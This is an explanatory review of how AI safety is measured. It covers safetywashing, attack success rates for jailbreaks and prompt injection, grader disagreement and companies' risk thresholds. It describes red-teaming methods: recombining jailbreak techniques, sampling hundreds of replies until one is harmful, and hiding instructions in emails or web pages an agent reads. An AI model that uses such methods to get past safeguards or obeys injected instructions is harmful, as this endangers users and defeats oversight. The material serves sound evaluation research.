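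The study's main limitation is the models it tested. The standard ones have seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Three of the 13 had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and such extreme cases probably raise every correlation in the table. Benchmarks might agree even less among frontier models with similar safeguards. The design also can't show which part of a scorer caused a disagreement, because the grading model, instructions and cutoff all changed together.

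### Safety scores that track capability

Safety benchmarks can also agree because they all measure a model's general capability rather than its safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, using 26 chat models. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those tests. They then correlated this score with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

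| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | .81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −.28 to −.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −.81 to −.88 |

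For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at .675 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, which lets a developer present a bigger model as a safer one. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also cite the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names. Desai and colleagues' refusal benchmarks illustrate the opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, which is assuming two things are the same because they share a name.

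Someone comparing two safety rankings could be badly misled if the raters used different benchmarks. Based on the table, a rater that used ETHICS and TruthfulQA would tend to rank the most capable models as safest, while one that used WMDP would tend to rank the same models as least safe.

When a benchmark's scores correlate strongly with capability, a higher score is weak evidence that the developer made any special effort on safety. The benchmark may still be accurate, since a more capable model may really be more truthful.

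Sometimes a safety score correlates with accuracy because its formula rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues tested measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure that also rewards accuracy, had a correlation of .955 with accuracy across language models. On the same questions, a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only .20 with accuracy.

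The models Ren and colleagues tested are more than two years old, but later work has found similar results. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. These findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Safety benchmarks for agents may be different, since *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found no link between three of them and success at agent tasks after adjusting for general knowledge.

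BBQ, a social bias benchmark, shows how a safety test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet companies often report it as their only bias result when they release a model.

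### How makers build their benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 38% of the makers based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The rest had no outside reference to keep their definitions of harm consistent with those of other makers, which helps to explain why the scores disagree.

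The benchmarks are more alike in what they leave out than in what they measure. About 81% test only risks that researchers already know well, using prompts or triggers fixed in advance, and 68% use a single exchange with the model. Two benchmarks could therefore give a model similar scores and both miss that it complies with harmful requests after ten messages.

The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of harm severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues add that one can infer little about risk from a failure rate without knowing how often people make such requests. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores differed about tenfold in the risk they would pose in use.

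One criticism of HarmBench is that it combines very different harms into one attack success rate. A model that fails only on requests for copyrighted text could get the same score as one that fails only on requests about chemical weapons.

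## Can attack success rates published by different developers be compared?

Attack success rates from different developers usually can't be compared. The rate is the share of harmful goals that testers got a system to fulfil, so it depends on the testers as well as the system. Even a single model can have very different rates. VentureBeat reports several from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is Anthropic's account of its tests of the model. In a coding task, attackers failed in all 200 tries. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. Extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%.

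### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken these rates to survival rates in a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one, doctors use those percentages to estimate survival among everyone who might take the drugs. An attack success rate likewise estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack will succeed. Four choices define that chance: the harmful goals, the conditions (such as what the attacker may change and whether filters are on), the criterion for success, and the rule for counting repeated tries at the same goal.

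According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: the two quantities being estimated must be worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity: each published rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

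Conceptual coherence resembles configural equivalence, since both concern whether two scores reflect the same thing, but conceptual coherence is stricter. For example, attack success rates within one try and within 100 tries both reflect how well a model resists attack, but a 20% rate within one try would indicate much weaker resistance than a 20% rate within 100 tries. Measurement validity covers the errors that make loadings and intercepts unequal. It also covers errors that two raters share, which equivalence tests can't detect.

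Badly chosen goals are one such error. In a study of 17 jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but a model that answers these requests isn't necessarily unsafe.

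### Repeated tries

Suppose an attack has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The measured success rate therefore depends on the number of tries allowed, even when the attack and the model stay the same.

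In a 2023 comparison, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of .89 for their own jailbreak method and .31 for an older one, both against Meta's Llama 2 13B. Their method sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful. For the older method, they generated only one reply per request. Their method may be better, but these two rates aren't enough to establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which the older method also gets 392 tries.

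They also repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at around 20% under almost all the settings, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 tries rose sharply as the settings made replies more random. More randomness lowered the chance of a harmful reply for many requests, but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a harmful reply in 49 tries.

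An attacker who can repeat a request many times may not need a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each, with the model set to give highly random replies. They got at least one successful reply for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods Chu and colleagues tested had reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the five-point gap means little. Llama 2 is also an old model, and newer ones may resist plain repetition much better. Still, a developer that reports a jailbreak's success over many tries should also report how often the unaltered request succeeds over the same number of tries.

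### Grader errors

Even when two developers count tries in the same way, their graders can distort the results. Suppose a share t of attacks truly succeeds. The grader correctly marks some of these as successes, and that share is its true-positive rate. The remaining 1 − t of attacks fail, but the grader wrongly marks some of them as successes too, and that share is its false-positive rate. Adding the two groups gives

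expected rate = true-positive rate × t + false-positive rate × (1 − t)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally easy to attack.

| System | True success rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Grader's accuracy | Expected published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | .76 | .16 | 80% | .46 |
| B | .50 | .90 | .30 | 80% | .60 |

System B looks much less safe than system A, although the same grader scored both and was right 80% of the time on each. Publishing the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

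The formula can also be written as

expected rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × t

This has the form of the factor model, with the false-positive rate as the intercept and the difference between the two rates as the loading. Both systems have a loading of .60, but their intercepts are .16 and .30. The grader therefore has metric but not scalar equivalence across the systems, and the whole gap of .14 comes from the intercepts. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct each measured rate by subtracting the intercept and dividing by the loading, which gives .50 for both systems.

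If the error rates are the same for every system, the measured success rates rank the systems correctly but understate the differences between them. With system B's error rates, true success rates of .20 and .40 would be measured as .42 and .54.

A grader's error rate may differ between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two of their graders often mistook a safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. OpenAI's grader made a similar error when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Errors can also depend on the attack, since attacks that make a model produce nonsense can cause false positives. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a grader's error rates separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack method, which they note jailbreak studies rarely do. Developers also use different graders,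 which may disagree about the same reply.

False positives inflate attack success rates much more when each goal is tried many times. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, a system that never gives a harmful reply will appear to fail on 98% of goals within 392 tries. Real errors are probably less independent, because a grader that misclassifies one refusal of a request may well misclassify the next. Even so, a false-positive rate that hardly affects a one-try result could account for most of the successes reported after hundreds of tries.

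### What developers report

Prompt injection is a good test case because developers now report it in some detail. In this kind of attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers three settings. The table gives the results with extended reasoning turned on.

| Setting | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Successful tries, without and with extra safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with |
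|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated, trained on the same scenarios with earlier models | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Automated, trained directly on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | Attacks by professional testers | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |

One developer could accurately report the coding result as 0.56% of attempts and another as 33% of scenarios (13 of 40). The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. With safeguards on, coding attacks succeeded half as often per attempt against Claude Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5 (0.09% compared with 0.18%), but attackers succeeded in five scenarios against Sonnet 5 and four against Opus 5. The difference of one scenario is too small to favor either model.

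Safeguards can affect attack success rates more than the choice of model does. In a test of browser use in Anthropic's Cowork product, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, eight times the rate for Opus 5. With safeguards, no attack succeeded against either model. Anthropic never runs Cowork without safeguards, so the result with safeguards is the relevant one for a customer choosing between the two models for browsing.

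The card also compares models from several developers, using 1,130 attacks from a competition organized with Gray Swan. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have such safeguards. This difference, if it has any effect, probably disadvantages Claude. Opus 5 still did better, with attackers succeeding within 15 tries 2.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because competition participants had attacked that model while developing their attacks.

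If one developer publishes a rate for a single try and another publishes a rate for 15 tries, the retry formula might convert between them. The next table shows the formula tested on the figures for Opus 5 and Sol, and on figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Success predicted by the formula | Success reported |
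|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of failing on each try in every scenario, and another always fails on a tenth of the scenarios and never on the rest. Both fail on 10% of single tries. Within ten tries, attackers break 65% of the first model's scenarios but still only 10% of the second's. If a developer publishes only a one-try rate or only a multi-try rate, readers therefore can't calculate the other without knowing how the successes are spread across scenarios.

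Success rates may not be comparable even when two reports use the same number of tries. Anthropic gave attackers 100 tries per scenario in an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5 and reported a success rate of 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. These rates count each attack separately, so they can't be compared with the 63.0% in the table, which counts any success within 100 tries.

OpenAI tested a different kind of attack and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every reply other than a refusal counts as a success for the attacker, Sol's attack success rate is 41%. FAR.AI found no reusable jailbreak for Sol in the same domain, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. OpenAI presents its figure as evidence of better training in the model itself, and describes filters and monitoring as further layers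 of protection. FAR.AI tested Sol through OpenAI's public service, where an attack has to get past the filters too. It also used its own attacks and counted only those that worked on most requests.

Press comparisons often obscure these distinctions. A VentureBeat table puts Opus 4.5's 4.7% beside 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's older o1, all under the heading of one attempt at coding. The 89% came from outside firms' tests of GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it, and the 5% was o1's rate for producing malicious code. The article says such differences make direct comparison difficult, but a reader who looks only at the table would conclude that o1 is about as robust as Opus 4.5 and far more robust than GPT-5.

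### FAR.AI's test of four models

A single tester can avoid many of these problems by running the same attacks on every model and grading the results the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI did this in the summer of 2026. The testers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 basic techniques, then recombined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks designed by an experienced tester. They tried the attacks on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Attacks that did well on a few requests advanced to a larger set. An attack counted as a reusable jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

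| Model | Reusable jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the conditions as identical, which is nearly true. In the first round, FAR.AI ran Claude and Sol at medium reasoning and Grok and Gemini at high reasoning. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have made Claude and Sol easier to attack and can't explain why the attacks on them failed.

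A cost has an advantage over a success rate, because it accounts for repeated tries instead of hiding them in the definition of success. Timm and colleagues calculate it roughly as

cost = price per try × attacks tried before one works × tries needed to test each attack

The price per try depends on what the developer charges. The estimated cost of jailbreaking Gemini is 4.8 times that of Grok, but FAR.AI found 3.5 times as many reusable jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini. The rest of the gap reflects what FAR.AI paid to run its tests. If Google doubled its prices, the cost of jailbreaking Gemini would double even if its safeguards stayed the same.

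The cost also depends on how the hypothetical attacker works. An attacker who first screens each attack on eight requests would spend a median of $164 on Grok and $393 on Gemini across the five domains. One who tests every attack in full would spend $925 and $3,300. FAR.AI's announcement puts the cost at $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, whereas the technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who screens first. The order of the models never changed when Timm and colleagues varied these assumptions, so it is much better supported than any of the dollar amounts.

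The figure for Claude and Sol is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. FAR.AI converted that number of attempts into dollars. If the test had used ten times as many attacks and none had worked, the bound would have been about ten times higher. Both models have the same bound, but they may not be equally secure.

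Grader errors affect this test too. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 replies by hand and found that the automated grader had missed 24% of the true jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At the biology rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten expert attacks passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But grader errors may partly explain why FAR.AI's random search found no reusable biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini.

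Timm and colleagues argue that grader errors don't affect the comparison between models, since the miss rates for Gemini (25%) and Grok 4.3 (23%) were similar. They couldn't estimate a miss rate for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models because a second review found no true jailbreaks in the 200 replies they checked, which came from earlier versions. That suggests successful attacks on those versions were rare, but it doesn't show how many the grader would have missed. Even so, a difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none would be hard to explain by grader errors alone.

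The cost leaves out much of what an attacker or a buyer would care about, including the attacker's time and skill and the risk that a developer closes the attacker's account. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and they tested models that answered prompts rather than agents that take actions. All 360 requests were harmful, so the cost doesn't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones.

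The most important omission is probably adaptive attacks, which use a model's replies to improve the next attempt. FAR.AI left these out because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, although Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every system tested could be jailbroken, though the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Those results predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are a good reason not to assume that no jailbreak exists where FAR.AI's test found none.

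## Do human and automated graders apply the same standard?

Two raters can run the same prompts on the same model and still publish different scores, because their graders apply different standards. Graders disagree in three ways, and averaging doesn't remove all of them.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | Grading more replies | Adding graders | Using one grader for both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
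| Noise | A grader changes its verdict on seeing the same reply again | Shrinks it | Shrinks it | Leaves it in the comparison |
| Constant severity | A grader takes 10 points off every system | No effect | Moves the score toward the panel's average | Cancels it |
| Varying severity | A grader takes 10 points off one developer's models, or off replies about health | No effect | Moves the score toward the panel's average | Leaves it in the comparison |

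Suppose a grader's random error on one reply has a standard deviation of 20 points, and graders' severity toward a given system has a standard deviation of 6. Averaging one grader's scores over 100 replies cuts the random error to 2 points but doesn't reduce the 6-point variation in severity. Averaging over nine graders would cut that variation to 2 points. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this and notes that a bias shared by every grader stays in the panel's average, however large the panel.

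They also had five language models answer 80 general questions and grade one another. In 51% of trials, a single randomly chosen grader ranked a different model first than the full panel did. Rotating the same number of gradings among all five graders cut this to 20%. A grader that is equally severe with every model doesn't change the ranking, so the graders must also have differed in how they treated particular models. One reason is that Qwen barely distinguished between the models. The average scores it gave the five models ranged from 7.87 to 8.02 out of 10, while Claude's ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. In the factor model, this means Qwen had a much lower loading than Claude.

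Automated graders can have similar correlations with human scores but differ widely in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above human graders on a 1,000-point scale, and the strictest averaged 189 below. Yet all the models' correlations with the human scores were between .47 and .56.

### Ordinary raters and unsafe conversations

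Human raters differ in severity even when they judge the same material. DICES-350 is a public set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an older Google chatbot, into unsafe replies. Each of 104 raters judged every conversation, producing 36,400 ratings. A 2025 many-facet Rasch analysis estimated the raters' severity and the conversations' difficulty together.

Asian raters flagged 39.1% of the conversations as unsafe, White raters 28.7% and raters of other races 33.9%. Age and gender made little difference. The gap between Asian and White raters was statistically significant (p = .025), but it comes from only 21 Asian and 25 White raters, and it doesn't show which group was right. Experts had rated 40% of the conversations as moderately or extremely harmful, close to the Asian raters' rate, but the experts and the Asian raters may have flagged different ones.

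The gap between Asian raters and raters of other races also varied by topic. For raters of other races, the log-odds of flagging a problem were 0.73 lower in conversations about gender and sex and 0.16 lower in miscellaneous conversations.

The same analysis simulated teams of different sizes. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 69.0% for eight and 70.3% for ten. Only two of the 12 team designs reached 70%, one with eight members and one with ten, and both were racially mixed. More diverse teams were more reliable, but they were also larger, so the simulation doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of size. A bigger team averages out its members' individual quirks but not a severity they share, so ten White raters would presumably still flag fewer conversations than ten Asian raters.

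### Psychiatrists and mental health advice

Expert graders don't always agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented mental health messages. After practicing with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

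| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Reliability of three psychiatrists' average |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | .295 | .556 |
| Severity of potential harm | .186 | .406 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | .161 | .366 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | .087 | .223 |
| All eight factors pooled | .269 | .525 |

Reliability here is the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies. The pooled figure of .269 is well below .40, the usual minimum. By the standard formula for averaging, reaching a reliability of .80 would require averaging ratings from about 11 psychiatrists for the pooled ratings and about 42 for boundaries. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of about 0.60 points) and least about those on ADHD (about 0.46 points), though the difference was modest.

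The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and later explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A, whose grades averaged 3.8, was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of −.203 for the boundaries factor and call the disagreement worse than chance. (Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.) Alpha can be negative just because one grader is consistently harsher than another, even if they don't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one grader gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1. Much of the psychiatrists' disagreement on boundaries looks like a consistent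 difference in harshness. The difference wasn't entirely constant, though, since their scores differed more for GPT-5's replies (an average deviation of 0.92) than for Llama 3.2's (0.65).

The interviews suggested that the ratings followed three clinical schools of thought. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might end the conversation. Expert C put cultural context first. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that more training would not have made them agree.

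The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The study had one psychiatrist per school, and none of them rated a reply twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement was noise. The paper also first describes 5 as the best score on every factor, then treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. Expert C's average of 4.73 on severity of harm could therefore mean that C found nearly every reply gravely dangerous or nearly every reply harmless. Only the first reading fits the paper's description of a consistently strict grader.

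### Model graders and the wording of the policy

Researchers can give a model grader the same case many times under reworded instructions, which would be hard to do with a person. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of agents' actions from two public benchmarks. They rephrased a safety policy, swapped in synonyms or moved its exceptions to the front, and three people checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

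| Grader | Verdicts that changed on a plain rerun | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini looked unstable because its verdicts changed even in the plain reruns, which measure noise, but it was hardly sensitive to wording. Some wording changes had larger effects than the averages suggest. Moving the exceptions changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, and restructuring sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini's.

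In tests by Weng and colleagues, making the policy lenient changed at least 32% of every grader's verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, while rewording it without changing its meaning never changed much more than 10% beyond the noise. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the graders react to real and cosmetic policy changes "with comparable strength".

They also report that 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts came from clear cases under an equivalent policy, where no change is justified. About half the cases in this analysis were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so changes scattered at random would give about 30%. The graders' instability therefore wasn't concentrated on hard cases, as one would hope it would be. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 31% isn't evidence that it is sensitive to wording, because rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than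 rerunning did.

The results depended more on the grader than on the wording. Pairs of graders agreed 63% to 88% of the time when grading the same cases.

### Six graders, six criteria and six languages

Agreement also depends on what graders look for. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's IMDA, had GPT-4o-Mini answer about 350 prompts. Most asked for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance, and 56 concerned violence and other overt harms. Six models then graded the answers in English and five other languages on six yes-or-no criteria: safety, refusal, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity.

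For violence and other overt harms, the graders' alpha was between .42 and .61 on safety, depending on the language, and about .9 on refusal. For regulated advice, their alpha on safety was slightly below zero in every language, even though pairs of graders gave the same verdict 74% to 79% of the time.

Raw agreement can be high while alpha is near zero if most graders give nearly every answer the same verdict. If one grader called every answer unsafe and the other five called every answer safe, pairs of graders would agree 67% of the time, even though none of them had distinguished good answers from bad ones. The actual grading came close to this. Claude Haiku marked most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all. GPT-4o-Mini, which had written the answers, gave all of them the same safety verdict in all six languages.

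Individual graders also applied different standards in different languages. In one case, Gemini marked a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked the same warnings.

### Graders that favor their own developer's models

How strictly a grader scores can also depend on who made the model it is grading. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded 3,000 of one another's messages about mental health, companionship and coaching. Gemini gave its own messages an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two graders gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman, who have built a competing grader, report this as a 0.99-point advantage for Gemini's own family.

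Some of that premium arises because Gemini gives higher scores in general. Across all the messages, it scored 0.70 points above the average of the other two graders. Since a third of the messages were its own, it must have scored the rest about 0.56 above that average, which leaves roughly 0.4 points of apparent favoritism. Keeman and Keeman describe Claude as mildly self-critical because it scored its own messages 0.12 below the other graders, but it scored everyone else's about 0.9 below them, so it graded its own comparatively leniently. Favoritism may not be the whole explanation in either case, because graders have less room to disagree about messages near the top of the scale.

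### The choice of an AI auditor

In some tests, another model acts as an auditor, playing the user and deciding what to ask next. Two raters can then use the same scenarios and grader but put different pressure on the tested model because their auditors differ. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied this at the Norwegian research institute Simula in *When No Benchmark Exists*. They tested three sizes of the Qwen model, each in a normal version and one altered to stop it refusing. They ran these models on eight Norwegian scenarios and varied the size of the auditor and the grader.

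In Gautam and colleagues' study, the tested model had the largest effect on scores (a partial eta squared of .52, on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by the auditor (.28) and the grader (.25). When they added GPT-5 as an auditor and grader, the auditor's effect rose to .39 and the grader's fell to .18. They argue that most of the grader's effect comes from some graders being consistently harsher than others, which cancels out when the same grader scores both models, whereas a new auditor changes the gap between the models. This is plausible, though they didn't measure how much cancels out. The argument also depends on the grader being competent, and the smallest one passed, or rated as minor, 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated as serious.

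A stronger auditor works like a harder test item. In the item response model, with a discrimination of 1.5, take two systems at safety levels 2 and 3:

| Auditor | Difficulty | Less safe system passes | Safer system passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 0 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Well matched | 2.5 | 32% | 68% | 36 points |
| Too strong | 5 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

Gautam and colleagues saw the last of these when GPT-5 was the auditor. It pushed the scores of all the unaltered models into a narrow band near the bottom. Riegler, one of the researchers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem" in Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*. A strong auditor is still the right choice for finding a model's worst failures, but a poor one for comparing two models that both fail under it.

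The team then compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 on 36 scenarios. Borealis scored higher at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 14.2 points, but at three of them it had more critical failures than Gemma on the language scenarios. Every comparison used the same large Qwen model as the auditor, so it is unknown whether Borealis would keep its lead with a different auditor.

### Is principled disagreement an error?

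Jafari and colleagues think it is a mistake to average ratings when experts disagree as the psychiatrists did. If Expert A gives a reply a 4 and Expert C gives it a 2, the average of 3 reflects neither expert's view of good care and creates a new standard that nobody chose or defended. *PluriHarms* (2026) similarly treats disagreement about harm as information worth keeping, because averaging can leave only a narrow set of values.

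The opposing case is that when ratings are used to compare companies, a difference between graders is an error whatever its cause. If Expert A grades one company's chatbot and Expert C grades another's, the second company will probably get a worse score on boundaries even if the chatbots are identical. Expert C may have excellent reasons, but they don't make the score any fairer to the company or more useful to a hospital choosing between the two.

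Both sides have a point, because graders disagree for different reasons. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. Graders may misunderstand the task, for example by marking a refusal unsafe because the question was dangerous. The policy may be ambiguous, as when it bans offensive language without saying whether quotations count. Or the graders may hold different values. The remedies are, respectively, better training, a clearer policy and a decision about whose values to include, but a majority vote doesn't show which one a case needs. Graders' stated reasons aren't a reliable guide either, since people often come up with reasons for their decisions afterwards. That is a further reason for caution about the psychiatrists' interviews.

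Clearer items could reduce the problem even where values differ. "Boundaries" combines at least two questions that the psychiatrists could probably have answered the same way: whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, and whether it suggests professional help. Experts A and C would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer should lower a model's score, but if both answers were published, a hospital could set that weight itself.

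## Do companies mean the same thing by a risk level?

AI developers use similar words for their risk levels but measure different things. In September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest of its levels. A month earlier, Anthropic had rated four kinds of risk from its models, none above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). OpenAI's level describes what a model could do without safeguards, while Anthropic's ratings describe the danger that remains with safeguards in place, so the labels alone don't show that Anthropic's models are less dangerous. Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which is a change in a safeguard rather than in what the models could do.

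### The thresholds of three companies

Developers also publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to take extra precautions. The table uses the definitions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy of April 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes all three. The last row adds Anthropic's risk ratings for contrast.

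| Area | Company and level | What triggers it | Baseline | Actor | Before or after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Novices with basic technical training | Before |
| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | A highly dangerous new threat, or a full production cycle without people | Not stated | Experts, or the model alone | Before |
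| Biology | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significant help with weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated | People with basic technical backgrounds | Before |
| Biology | Anthropic, novel weapons | Significant help toward damage far beyond COVID-19 | Not stated | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Before |
| Biology | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Actors with low to medium resources | Before |
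| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Not stated | Not stated | Before |
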